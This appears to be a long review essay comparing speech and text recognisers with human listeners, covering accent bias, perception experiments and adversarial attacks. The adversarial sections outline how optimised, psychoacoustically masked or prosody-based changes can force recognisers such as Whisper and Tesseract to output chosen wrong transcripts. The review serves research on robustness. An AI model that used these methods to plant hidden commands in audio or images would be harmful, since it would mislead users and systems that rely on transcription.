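In an example from Haq and colleagues, a customer with a regional British accent asked, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", and a recogniser transcribed it as "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The language model that was supposed to look up the answer never received the supermarket's name, so it did nothing. Bias against the customer's accent could not have caused this, because the language model had no information about the accent. Across the 11 set-ups, those with a higher word error rate also carried out fewer requests correctly (a correlation of −0.93).

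Recognition errors matter more in hiring. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports a warning from the researcher Allison Koenecke about HireVue, a company whose software transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. If the recogniser makes more mistakes on some accents, those applicants' answers will read worse and may score lower, even if the scoring itself is fair. HireVue told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers evaluate candidates only on job-related skills.

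Many newer models process sound directly, without a separate transcript, so the speaker's voice can affect their responses as well as which words they recognise. *VIBE* (2026) tests such models on open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or reviewing a candidate, using recordings of people with different accents reading set texts aloud. The models' responses differed by accent, most when they gave advice (a bias score of 8.25 on one collection of recordings) and least when they reviewed candidates (1.97). Models that were more biased on one collection also tended to be more biased on another with different speakers and texts (a rank correlation of 0.76), so the bias seems to be a fairly stable property of each model.

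Using set texts removes differences in what people say, but it does not separate mishearing from judgement, because a model may mishear one reader more than another. Researchers could separate them by having the model score the recordings and then score only its own transcripts of them. Suppose two people read the same interview answer. From the recordings, the model gives them 8.0 and 7.1 out of 10. From its transcripts alone, it gives them 7.9 and 7.5. (These numbers are invented.)

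gap from the recordings = gap from misheard words + gap from the voice

0.9 = 0.4 + 0.5

Mistakes in the transcript explain 0.4 of the 0.9 points, which leaves 0.5 for the voice. This could reflect the accent, but also hesitation, a slower pace or a poor microphone. The calculation also assumes that the transcript a model writes on request contains the same mistakes that influenced its score. That may not be true for a model that works from the sound.

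*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) uses voice cloning to produce the same words in six accents, which removes most other differences between speakers. A language model then rated the replies of three speech models from 1 to 5. Averaged over the three, accent had no significant effect on the ratings, but most replies received a 3, so small differences would not have shown. When the language model compared replies in pairs, the replies to Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The speech models were about equally polite to everyone, since 88% of the respectfulness comparisons were ties.

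The disadvantage was therefore mainly in the quality of the replies, which mishearing would also affect. A model that misses a word in the question will give a less helpful answer, but no less polite a one. Transcripts of the cloned recordings would help to show whether the models misheard. If they heard every word correctly and still gave worse answers to Eastern European voices, the solution would be to pass only the text to the model that writes the reply, rather than to make the recogniser more accurate.

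## Can changes that people overlook mislead a recogniser?

Very small changes can mislead a recogniser badly. A computer search can find alterations to recordings that raise a recogniser's word error rate (WER) from about 5% to 75%, while listeners still transcribe about 95% of the words correctly. It is less certain that listeners don't notice these alterations, because many studies tested few people or none.

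An adversarial example is an input altered by optimisation so that a model errs while a person perceives little or no change. Researchers choose these alterations because they cause errors, whereas accents, emotions and speaking rates vary for reasons unrelated to the recogniser.

### Finding the most harmful change

Let x be the input, y the correct transcript and δ the change. The task is to find

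the δ that maximises loss(x + δ, y), subject to D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

The loss is high when the recogniser gives the correct transcript a low probability. D measures how much the altered input differs from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed. In a targeted search, researchers choose a wrong transcript and make it as probable as possible. They usually have full access to the recogniser's weights, so they can calculate how any small change in the input would affect the output.

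D should measure what people perceive, which is difficult. Many researchers use squared differences between pixels or sound samples, but these ignore how people see and hear. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, point out that a small change can be clearly audible while a larger one is hidden by the speech. They limited their changes to a hundredth of the speech's energy and raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser from 2% to 36%. Noise at that level is often audible in a quiet room, so their limit does not guarantee that listeners would miss the change.

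Random noise does far less harm than optimised noise of the same strength, because most of its effects cancel out. Suppose a second of sound has 16,000 samples, and shifting any one of them slightly moves the recogniser one step towards "pen" or "pan". Random shifts typically produce a net movement of about √16,000, or 126, steps towards one word or the other. If every shift moves it towards "pen", the total is 16,000 steps. Optimised noise could therefore have the same effect with 126 times less amplitude, which is 42 dB quieter.

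Real recognisers are much more complex, but Olivier and Raj (2022) measured a difference of about this size in *There is more than one kind of robustness*. The largest version of Whisper had a WER of 1.6% on clean recordings and 32.6% when white noise was as strong as the speech. Optimised noise with one ten-thousandth of the power of that white noise (40 dB lower) raised the WER to 34.1%.

### Why a string is harder to change than a label

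An image classifier outputs one label, so its only possible error is to output the wrong one. A recogniser outputs a string, which can go wrong in three ways. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these with the word "coat". An insertion gives "coats", a substitution gives "cost" and a deletion gives "cot".

It is easy to make a recogniser misread text but hard to make it produce a particular misreading, because every letter of the chosen string has to come out right. Context also makes it harder to change a single letter. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, explain that an alteration that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", although it affects the same two letters, because the encoder also uses the rest of the word. For the same reason, according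 to Chen, Sun and Xu (2020), in *FAWA*, an attacker must also alter the neighbouring letters, which makes the change larger and easier to see.

### Early results on printed words

Song and Shmatikov tried to mislead Tesseract, a popular open-source program for reading printed text. They took 120 pairs of words with similar spellings but opposite meanings, such as "hire" and "fire", and altered images of one word so that Tesseract would output the other. They succeeded for at least 90% of the words in 14 of 16 fonts, and for 79% in Courier, the font with the lowest success rate. In Tesseract's output for one email, a promise to increase the number of American troops in Afghanistan became a decision to decrease it. The rest of the text came out correctly, so a reader of the output would have had little reason to suspect an error.

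The altered images did not mislead other recognisers. One of these, OCRopus, first turns every pixel black or white, which removes nearly all of a faint change. Printing and scanning also made the attack harder, because a change strong enough to survive them usually made the image so noisy that Tesseract rejected it. Song and Shmatikov still succeeded with some examples. Tesseract read a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority", but the change was about five times as large as in a purely digital example and plainly visible.

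Yuan and colleagues reported a success rate of over 99.9% in misleading a recogniser on words cropped from photographs of things such as street signs. In one example, the recogniser read "IMPORTED" as "BUSINESS". The wrong word always had as many letters as the right one in these tests, so the success rate is weak evidence of how easily a change can lengthen or shorten the output.

Even faint specks are visible on a clean white page, so Chen and colleagues confined their changes to a watermark behind the text. They misled a recogniser called Calamari every time, using five fonts. They argue that readers naturally ignore watermarks because they are so used to them. If so, readers see the watermark but treat it as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues also used similar watermarks to make recognition more accurate, so changes that mean nothing to a reader can help a recogniser as well as harm it.

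All these recognisers are now old, and the researchers had full access to their weights. The success rates show what was possible under those conditions, but they don't measure how often a current system would misread a document.

### People and a recogniser with the same noise

In *Benign Adversarial Attack*, Sang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared people and a recogniser directly. They added noise at eight strengths to images of single letters. The noise was either optimised to mislead the recogniser or random (Gaussian). Each of 77 people identified the letters in 450 images.

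As the optimised noise grew stronger, the recogniser's accuracy collapsed while people continued to do well. Stronger random noise sharply reduced people's accuracy but left the recogniser's fairly stable. Sang and colleagues conclude that the recogniser uses image features that people cannot perceive. Optimised noise disrupts these features, but enough of them survive random noise for the recogniser to identify the letter.

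The second result has a simpler explanation. The recogniser was trained on letters with similar random noise, which people mostly had not practised reading. A recogniser trained only on clean letters might have done as badly as people, or worse.

The two kinds of noise also differed in strength. At the lowest level, the optimised noise could change a pixel by at most 0.10, while the random noise typically changed it by about 0.22. People may therefore have scored better with optimised noise partly because it was weaker. This does not affect the more important comparison, between people and the recogniser within each kind of noise. However, people saw only single letters and could not use the rest of a word, so the results may not hold for ordinary reading.

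### Jumbled and misspelt text

Typed text contains no pixels to alter, but its spelling can be changed, and people can still read it with some effort. In 2006, the psychologist Keith Rayner and colleagues measured how fast people read sentences with jumbled words. Reading slowed by 11% when the jumbled letters were inside the words, 26% when they were at the ends and 36% when they were at the beginnings. People understood the sentences, but they did not necessarily overlook the changes.

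Programs that process text used to be much less tolerant. Song and Shmatikov mention several studies from before 2018 in which typos and stray characters made text classifiers and translation systems less accurate. One remedy, built by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues in 2017, was a recurrent network that received each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between. "Cambridge" and "Cmabrigde" are identical in this form, so jumbling the middle of a word has no effect on the network. But "form" and "from" are identical too, so the network has to tell them apart by context.

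Large language models usually receive text as familiar fragments of words, and a misspelling replaces these with unusual ones, but the better models can still work out the intended words. In 2023, Qi Cao and colleagues scrambled all the letters of each word and asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences, which is often too hard for people. GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences from the original text. Its knowledge of which words are likely to appear together probably explains much of this, since the other words in a sentence leave few plausible ways to unscramble each one. That knowledge would help much less with an unfamiliar surname or a part number.

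### Hiding a change under louder sound

Early adversarial recordings often contained audible noise. In the listening tests in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the recording, but nobody heard the phrase that the recogniser was meant to output. Even when given a list of phrases, at most 8% picked the right one.

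Researchers then tried to hide the noise by using psychoacoustic masking, the tendency of a loud sound to make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression relies on the same effect, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) applied it to adversarial examples. The masking threshold is the level below which a sound is inaudible at a given moment and frequency. A search can replace the simple limit on δ with a penalty for exceeding this threshold:

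penalty = average over frequencies of max(0, level of the change − masking threshold)

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 40 dB at 1,000 Hz and 15 dB at 4,000 Hz while somebody pronounces a vowel. A 30 dB change is inaudible at 1,000 Hz and adds nothing to the penalty, but at 4,000 Hz it exceeds the threshold by 15 dB and is penalised. The search therefore puts most of the change where the speech is loud.

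In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used this penalty to hide changes in 1,000 recordings, choosing a different sentence for the recogniser to output for each one. The recogniser output the chosen sentence without error for all 1,000, whereas it had transcribed only 59% of the unaltered recordings without error.

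They also recruited 80 people online for three listening tests, each with different participants:

| Test | Unaltered recordings | Changes hidden by masking | Older method without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Chose the unaltered recording as the more natural of two | – | 66% | 82% |
| Called two recordings identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking clearly worked better than the older method, and listeners who heard only one recording could not reliably detect the change. But when they could compare both versions, they chose the original 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the change was still perceptible.

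Making the changes robust to echo made them much easier to hear. In simulated rooms, the recogniser still transcribed about half of the robust masked recordings as the chosen sentence. Listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones in the same test.

### Changing the delivery instead of adding noise

People may overlook a change they can hear if it sounds like normal speech. In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues altered the prosody of utterances (their pitch, rhythm and loudness) without adding separate noise. They could only submit recordings to the recognisers and see the transcripts. They got the wrong transcript they were aiming for 84.9% of the time, averaged over five recognisers.

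People had little trouble with the altered recordings. The 168 listeners had a WER of 4.68% on them, compared with 2.15% on the originals and 18.8% on recordings made with an older noise-based method. They rated the naturalness and quality of the altered recordings at 3.58 out of 5, against 3.77 for the originals. The researchers did not ask them to spot a change, and someone who never hears the original has no reason to be suspicious of a slightly longer vowel or a higher pitch.

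This experiment is the closest to an ordinary change of style, because people vary their prosody all the time. It suggests that some fairly natural ways of saying a sentence can make a recogniser output a particular wrong one. A speaker would rarely do this by chance, though, since the search needed an average of 1,157 attempts for each success. The search succeeded more often when the wrong phrase sounded like the right one. A speaker could cause an accidental error much more easily, because it would not have to match a particular phrase.

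### Current recognisers and their listeners

Newer recognisers are still vulnerable. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted recordings into the internal features of a speech network, searched for slight changes to these features that would cause recognition errors, and used a second network to turn the altered features back into sound. The word error rate (WER) of Whisper's small version rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. When the search did not reward errors, the WER was only 6.6%, so the conversion itself added few errors.

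The changes were optimised only on that version of Whisper, but the same recordings raised the error rates of recognisers with quite different designs. The largest Whisper had a WER of 53%, and two CTC recognisers had about 40% and 42%. The changes also worked when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a phone's microphone. In a small test with three speakers, the WER was 78%, against 7% for unaltered recordings played the same way. These results suggest that many recognisers depend on some of the same properties of the sound, and that those properties remain after playback and re-recording.

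Ten volunteers in Liao and colleagues' study compared 100 altered recordings with the originals and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. Their word error rate when transcribing the altered recordings was 5.47%, so the speech was still intelligible. The 86% is harder to interpret because the paper describes no identical pairs for comparison. When Qin and colleagues played listeners two identical recordings, the listeners called them identical only 85% of the time, so Liao's volunteers may have noticed nothing. But if Liao's volunteers would have judged, say, 98% of identical pairs indistinguishable, they noticed the change in about one pair in eight.

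*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports a stricter listening test. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment took an ABX test with 12 pairs of recordings, and their average accuracy was not significantly above chance. However, individual scores varied a lot, and the test was too short to rule out a modest ability to hear the changes. The changes were designed to disrupt programs that remove noise from speech, rather than recognisers, and they made those programs produce unintelligible output. Changes that experts can barely hear, if at all, can therefore seriously disrupt at least one kind of speech software.

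Hidden changes can also affect speech tokenisers, which turn sound into discrete units that a language model can process. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) used masking to alter recordings for tokenisers and asked listeners to compare them with the originals. It concludes from their ratings that the words and the speaker's voice were preserved. Both matter for normal use of the recordings, but listeners can rate both highly even if they hear a difference.

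Overall, there is good evidence that people still understand the speech, and weaker evidence that they cannot hear the changes.

### Do hidden changes explain errors on ordinary styles?

Sensitivity to optimised noise does not imply equal sensitivity to accents or to background noise. Olivier and Raj's results show how far the different kinds of robustness can diverge. They tested Whisper alongside a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings that was also the source of the test material:

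| Recogniser | WER, clean | WER, white noise as strong as the speech | WER, optimised noise 40 dB quieter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

SpeechBrain and Whisper small are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech, but Whisper had far more training data, from much more varied sources. Whisper made many fewer errors than SpeechBrain with white noise, but almost as many with noise optimised to cause errors. Varied training data can therefore make a recogniser more robust to ordinary disturbances while barely reducing its worst-case weaknesses, so adversarial examples are poor evidence against the view that accent errors come from a lack of varied training data.

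Robustness to one kind of optimised change does not carry over well to another. Liao and colleagues tested versions of Whisper trained on recordings with optimised noise. On LibriSpeech, older noise-based methods raised the WER of these versions to at most 39%, but the new method raised it to 67–71%.

Ordinary and optimised changes can still produce similar errors. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 speech models on material such as medical conversations, air traffic control and accented speech. The models invented text more often on material that differed more from LibriSpeech (a correlation of 0.91). They also invented more text when the audio was altered with optimised noise, white noise, or changes of pitch or speed. These results do not establish a common cause, but an attention decoder may rely more on its language prior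 whenever the sound gives it too little usable information, whether because of an unfamiliar accent or optimised noise.

An accent may alter some of the same properties of speech as changes that people overlook, but it also alters vowels and rhythms that people can hear. To find out which of these differences cause a recogniser's errors, researchers would have to alter each one separately in the same recordings and count the errors after each change.

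The comparison also favours people, because researchers optimise the changes against a recogniser and then test people on the same changes. People therefore never face the changes that would mislead them most. Nobody can inspect a listener's brain as a program can inspect a recogniser's weights. Small changes of pitch and speed earlier in a sentence can influence whether a listener hears "pill" or "peel", and a search with full access to the listener's brain might find slight changes that reliably make the listener hear the wrong word.

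## How do listeners and recognisers differ on the same speech?

In noise, the best recognisers now make about as few errors as people, and sometimes fewer. How they compare depends on the kind of noise, the language, the room and the listener. Even when they make the same number of errors, people and recognisers tend to get different words wrong, and several experiments suggest that they use different cues.

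### Noise, language and room

Patman and Chodroff tested native British listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on the same English sentences, which speakers had read with and without a cotton face mask. The researchers added either steady noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech or pub noise. Whisper large-v3 made significantly fewer errors than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they performed equally well. The listeners did better than the other recognisers.

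Whisper's success may come from the amount of speech it was trained on. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 was trained on more than 500 years of speech and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours, or 40 days. People reach similar accuracy after only a few years of listening. Knowledge of which words are likely to occur together probably doesn't explain Whisper's success, because the sentences had no context and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it.

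Hoffner and colleagues compared the speech reception thresholds of people and recognisers. On unpredictable sentences in American English, the largest Whisper model did about as well as someone with mild hearing loss. On German speech in rooms with echo, it trailed human listeners by at least 5.9 dB. They also estimate that, without its 4.9 dB disadvantage in German, the same model could do better than people with normal hearing on American English in a room without echo. This extrapolation is hard to reconcile with the result for unpredictable sentences unless the type of sentence matters a great deal.

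Part of the gap between people and Whisper in rooms may come from having two ears rather than from recognising speech better. Some of the noise came from a particular direction, and people can separate it from the speaker using differences in the sound reaching each ear. Whisper processes a single channel of sound, so it lacks this information.

The comparison can depend on who is listening. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser tailored to one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers who transcribed 25 of the speaker's utterances had an average character error rate of 118%, so the speech was effectively unintelligible to them. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them had 42%. The recogniser did better than the strangers but significantly worse than the best assistant,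 who knew what the speaker was likely to say and was used to understanding the speech without seeing the speaker's face.

*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) compares both the accuracy and the answers of four recognisers and human listeners on non-native speech in noise. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially when the noise was loud. A researcher could use Whisper to estimate how many words listeners would miss, but not which ones.

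### Commands and questions in Arabic

The Arabic experiment in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* found no significant difference in accuracy between 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing and two recognisers, Whisper and the commercial service TurboScribe. This is weak evidence that the listeners and recognisers are equally accurate, because two recognisers are too few to reveal a moderate difference. The listeners could also replay each sentence as often as they liked.

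The published error rates seem to contain a mistake. Half of the 40 sentences were commands and half were questions, so each overall rate should lie between the rate for commands and the rate for questions. In 19 of 20 cases, however, the overall rate equals the sum of the two. For Whisper at +5 dB, for example, 7% for commands and 8% for questions are reported as 15% overall. The one exception is the sighted listeners' rate in the loudest noise, where 32% and 18% are reported as 40%.

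| Word error rate | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted listeners, published overall rate | 5% | 12% | 25% | 40% |
| Whisper, published overall rate | 6% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Sighted listeners, average of commands and questions | 2.5% | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Whisper, average of commands and questions | 3% | 7.5% | 15% | 22.5% |

If the error rates for commands and questions are correct, the true overall rates are their averages, which are about half the published totals. At −10 dB, the loudest noise, the sighted listeners would have got 75% of the words right instead of 60%, and Whisper 77.5% instead of 55%. That would put Whisper slightly ahead, whereas the published totals put the listeners ahead at every noise level, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them copes better with loud noise.

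All three groups of listeners (sighted, blind and hearing-impaired) made fewer errors on questions than on commands, and the advantage grew with the noise. The recognisers showed no significant difference (p = 0.30). These comparisons do not depend on the totals. The paper suggests that people use the rising pitch and drawn-out ending of an Arabic question, while recognisers mostly use the individual sounds. The questions may also have contained easier words, but those should have helped the recognisers too. With only two recognisers, however, the test could have missed a small benefit, and in the loudest noise Whisper made fewer errors on questions (20%) than on commands (25%).

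People and recognisers also left out different function words. About three quarters of the function words the sighted listeners left out were quantifiers, such as "some", or conjunctions, such as "and". The recognisers' omissions were spread almost evenly over five classes of function word, but each class had only three to six omissions, so this could be chance. The paper's explanation is that people leave out words that add little information, whereas recognisers leave out words that are hard to hear.

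### The same word with and without its sentence

*Accented sentence and word recognition* compares how well Whisper and 75 people recognised the last words of 300 English sentences. Half of the 20 speakers had an American accent and half had a Mexican Spanish one. A third of the sentences made the last word easy to predict, as in "The farmer milked the cows". The rest ended unexpectedly, as in "The farmer milked the nose", and some of these also contained an invented word, such as "barmer" for "farmer". The researchers tested each last word both in its sentence and on its own, cut from the same recording.

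Whisper made more errors on the Spanish-accented speakers, and larger versions of it made fewer errors overall. People were more accurate than Whisper on separate words. Hearing a word in a sentence helped people only when the sentence made the word predictable, whereas any sentence helped Whisper, even one that made no sense.

A nonsensical sentence does little to help a recogniser predict the word, but it contains a second or two of the same voice. Whisper may need that much sound to interpret a speaker's vowels, while people can manage with a single word. The paper also suggests, more simply, that Whisper's training data may contain few single-word recordings. Training on more short recordings would help to decide between these explanations, since unfamiliarity would be the cause if Whisper's disadvantage on single words then disappeared.

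Sentence context may also have both helped and hindered people. Hearing more of the voice could have helped them, while expecting "cows" made "nose" harder to recognise. People may therefore have used the speaker's voice even though unpredictable sentences gave them no overall gain.

### Shuffled, reversed and stretched speech

Adolfi and colleagues distorted recordings in ways psychologists had already tried on listeners, to find out which properties of speech people and recognisers depend on. They used four recognisers with different designs, all trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, that got about 80% of the words right without distortion. None had trained on the distortions.

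| Distortion | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the sound samples within short windows | Accuracy falls sharply as the windows grow | Same pattern; speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Playing each short window backwards | Perfect with windows of 5 to 50 ms, partly intelligible above 100 ms | Close match |
| Speeding up or slowing down | Worse in both directions, faster when sped up | Same lopsided curve |
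| Averaging the sound within blocks of time and frequency, like pixelating a picture | Better than with reversed windows of the same length | Same advantage |
| Replacing parts with noise or silence | Accuracy falls, recovers and falls again as the gaps shorten | Recognisers disagree; wav2vec 2.0 comes closest |
| Inserting silences into sped-up speech | Accuracy recovers | No recovery |

Comparing the curves for shuffled and reversed speech can show which information matters. Reversing a window changes the order of events but keeps the mix of frequencies, and a 50 ms window is shorter than most vowels. Shuffling 2 ms windows, however, scrambles everything above 500 Hz, because one cycle of a 500 Hz tone lasts 2 ms. Those frequencies carry much of what distinguishes one vowel from another, which would explain why people and recognisers fail at about the same point.

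Adolfi and colleagues also divided speech into different numbers of frequency bands. Within each band, they used noise to replace either the envelope (the slow rise and fall in loudness) or the fine structure (the rapid vibration underneath it). More bands helped both people and recognisers when the speech's envelope was kept, and harmed both when its fine structure was kept.

Weerts and colleagues found less agreement in a different set of tests. According to Adolfi and colleagues, they compared three recognisers with people on tests that included speech with its loudest or quietest parts cut off, speech with some of its changes over time or frequency removed, and speech against a competing talker. The recognisers depended on some of the same properties of speech as people did, but differed in others, including their use of fine structure. A transformer first trained on untranscribed sound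 was the most like people, both in these tests and in Adolfi and colleagues' tests with gaps.

An older difference looks more like a result of training. Lippmann and Carlson (1997), in *Speech recognition by humans and machines under conditions with severe channel variability*, point out that people readily understand speech after a filter has removed everything above 3 kHz, or everything below 1 kHz. Recognisers trained on unfiltered speech did much worse on both. The frequencies left by either filter therefore carry enough information to understand speech, but the recognisers could not manage with only part of the range they had been trained on. People have had some practice with missing high frequencies, since telephones traditionally cut them off.

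### Silences inserted into fast speech

The most striking result in Adolfi and colleagues' experiments comes from repackaged speech. An experimenter first speeds up a recording without changing its pitch, then cuts it into short chunks and inserts silence between them. If the speed-up factor is c and each chunk lasts d, the original duration returns when

silence after each chunk = (c − 1) × d

*Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which speech was sped up to three times its normal speed and divided into 40 ms chunks. Each chunk contained what had been 120 ms of speech, and adding 80 ms of silence restored that duration. The sped-up speech was unintelligible without the silences but intelligible with them, even though they added no information about the words.

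The speed at which speech becomes unintelligible varies between listeners and recordings. *Repackaging speech*, a web page with sound examples, describes three times normal speed as still just about manageable and higher speeds as unintelligible to most listeners. People's accuracy is best when the silences in sped-up speech roughly make up for the time lost, and it declines when they are longer.

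None of the four recognisers recovered. Their accuracy was already poor on greatly sped-up speech and fell steadily as the silences grew longer, with no improvement even when the silences restored the original duration. Adolfi and colleagues tried many combinations of speed and chunk length, so they would probably have found a recovery if one had occurred under slightly different conditions from those in the human experiments.

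Researchers have several explanations for why people recover. One is that the silences restore the spacing of the sudden rises in loudness that mark syllables. Another is that the brain follows speech with a rhythm of about three to nine cycles per second, close to the rate of syllables. With the 40 ms chunks and 80 ms silences, a new chunk begins 8.3 times per second, just within that range. A third is that the brain analyses speech over short and long stretches at once, and uses the long ones when detail in the short ones is distorted.

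Adolfi and colleagues argue that all these explanations involve mechanisms that current recognisers lack. They conclude that more varied training or larger networks would not produce the recovery, which might require substantial changes in design. If they are right, this would be evidence that some of the gap between people and recognisers comes from a different kind of processing.

However, their experiment does not test that conclusion. All four recognisers had trained on the same collection of audiobooks, and none had trained on speech with inserted silences. The paper suggests that training on the distortions could close some gaps for practical purposes. A direct test would be to train a recogniser on speech with varied speeds, pauses and interruptions, but no repackaged speech, and then see whether inserted silences help it. Training on repackaged speech would be less informative, because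 people recover without that practice.

Silence may also help people overcome a limit that recognisers don't have. A listener has to process sped-up speech as it arrives, so a pause may allow the brain to catch up. The recognisers received whole recordings and could not run out of time. However, de la Cruz-Pavía, Villegas and colleagues, in *The role of syllabic rhythm in speech perception across languages*, explain that English becomes intelligible again only if each chunk and its silence together last about as long as a normal syllable. This favours an explanation based on rhythm over one based only on extra time.

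Some theories assume that dividing speech into units is so hard to compute that any successful system must use much the same shortcut. Another possibility, raised by Adolfi and colleagues, is that the problem is easier than that. Many solutions could then work on normal speech, and there would be less reason to expect a recogniser and a brain to find the same one.

There appears to be no published retest on Whisper or later recognisers. A retest on Whisper would be more informative than another on audiobook-trained models, because its training differs greatly from theirs in amount and variety. If Whisper recovered, the claim that training can't help would be wrong. If it did not, the claim would be stronger, although Whisper's training data probably contained very little speech with regular silences inside words.

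Building rhythms into a model might be another way to test the explanations, but this work is at an early stage. *Neuro-oscillatory models of cortical speech processing* describes TEMPO, a model that uses several brain rhythms to divide speech into syllables, but nobody had yet implemented it and tested it on real speech. *The story behind our study on rhythm-based speech processing* describes a newer model that uses rhythms at several levels to help predict what comes next, and its developers report that it can process compressed speech. To be relevant to the dispute, such a model would have to transcribe ordinary speech about as well as the recognisers and also recover when silences are inserted.

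### A missing sound

In earlier experiments, people heard a word as complete when noise replaced one of its sounds, an effect called phonemic restoration, but not when silence did. Noise could plausibly have covered the sound, whereas silence makes it clear that the sound is missing.

Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2026), in *Under the Hood*, looked for the same effect inside wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3. They altered an "m", "n", "r" or "l" near the end of each of 30 real words and 30 invented ones, such as the "m" in "taxonomy". Small classifiers then used the numbers each recogniser's encoder had computed for that moment to predict whether the missing sound was voiced, where in the mouth a speaker would produce it and how.

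The classifiers did best when noise was added over the sound, worse when silence replaced it, and worst when noise replaced it. People, by contrast, do better when noise replaces a sound than when silence does. When noise replaced the sound, 74% of the errors for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% of those for Whisper were fricatives, such as "s" or "f", which are themselves noisy. These errors suggest that the noise did so much harm because the encoders represented it as part of the word, while people hear it as a separate sound covering the word.

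The two results are not quite equivalent, because restoration in people is an impression that the sound is present, whereas the classifiers measured how well the sound could be identified. The classifiers also tested only Whisper's encoder. Its decoder might still have transcribed "taxonomy" correctly, because almost no other English word fits the remaining sounds.

The errors with silence may help explain the failure on repackaged speech. When silence replaced the sound, the most common confusions were with plosives such as "p" and "t" (31% of errors for wav2vec 2.0 and 41% for Whisper). A speaker briefly blocks the air to make a plosive, so silence within a word is normally a cue for one. Repackaging inserts such silences many times per second. A recogniser could therefore do badly because it mistakes them for plosives, which training might correct. However, people know the same cue and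 still recover.

### Sounds changed by their neighbours

People and recognisers seem to have more in common when a sound changes because of the next one. English speakers often say "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because they close their lips early for the "p". Listeners usually hear "clean" without noticing the change. They are less likely to accept "cleam spoon" as "clean spoon", because speakers don't close their lips for an "s".

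In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) tested wav2vec 2.0 on recordings from other researchers' experiment with 26 American listeners. Like the listeners, the model restored the intended consonant more often when the next sound explained the change. It also did so for word pairs that never occurred in its transcribed training data, such as "mad brother" pronounced "mab brother". Knowledge of common phrases can't explain all of this, since the model transcribed an altered "great match" as "greak match", although "great match" occurred 43 times in that data.

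But wav2vec 2.0 also restored the consonant in about 40% of cases where the next sound did not explain the change, and it restored consonants more often overall than the listeners did. It may rely more than people do on whether a string is a real word. The listeners also had a different task. They first heard "clean" alone and then decided whether it occurred in the sentence, so they were comparing two pronunciations, while wav2vec 2.0 only had to transcribe the sentence. People asked to transcribe it would probably have corrected more of the odd pronunciations.

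When the researchers changed the neighbouring sound, the recogniser's output changed in the same direction as people's responses do. This is better evidence that recognisers and people share a cue than similar error curves would be. It also shows that a recogniser can learn such a cue from ordinary speech without special training.

### Slowing the right words

*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used reverse correlation to test how speech rate affects which word listeners hear in pairs such as "pill" and "peel", whose vowels differ in both quality and length. Slower speech between about 0.8 and 0.3 seconds before the word made listeners more likely to hear "pill", because the vowel then seemed short by comparison. Slower speech in the last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds made them more likely to hear "peel". Native speakers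 of English, French, Mandarin and Japanese all showed this pattern.

Timing strongly affected non-native listeners even when the vowels were clear. French speakers recognised an unaltered "peel" 76.8% of the time. Favourable timing raised this to 98.4% and unfavourable timing lowered it to 43.2%. Timing barely affected native English speakers until the researchers added noise, echo and distortion. Native speakers also used timing when "fool" was badly synthesised, recognising it 32% of the time with normal timing and 66.4% with favourable timing.

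Tuttösí and colleagues then built a speech synthesiser that slows only words with long vowels, such as "peel", and the sounds just before and after them. They tested it on 56 French speakers, who picked the word they had heard from four options. The table shows their errors in sentences with one such word. The averages weight the two types of vowel equally.

| Version | Words like "peel" | Words like "pill" | Average |
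|---|---|---|---|
| Fast baseline | 60.2% | 16.9% | 39% |
| Whole sentence slowed | 37.6% | 29.7% | 34% |
| All test words slowed | 29.5% | 28.9% | 29% |
| Only words like "peel" slowed | 29.5% | 16.9% | 23% |

Slowing the whole sentence improved recognition of long vowels but harmed recognition of short ones. The paper's abstract states that this common way of speaking to foreigners increased errors, but errors rose only for short vowels, and the average error in these sentences fell by about five points. Targeted slowing was still clearly better.

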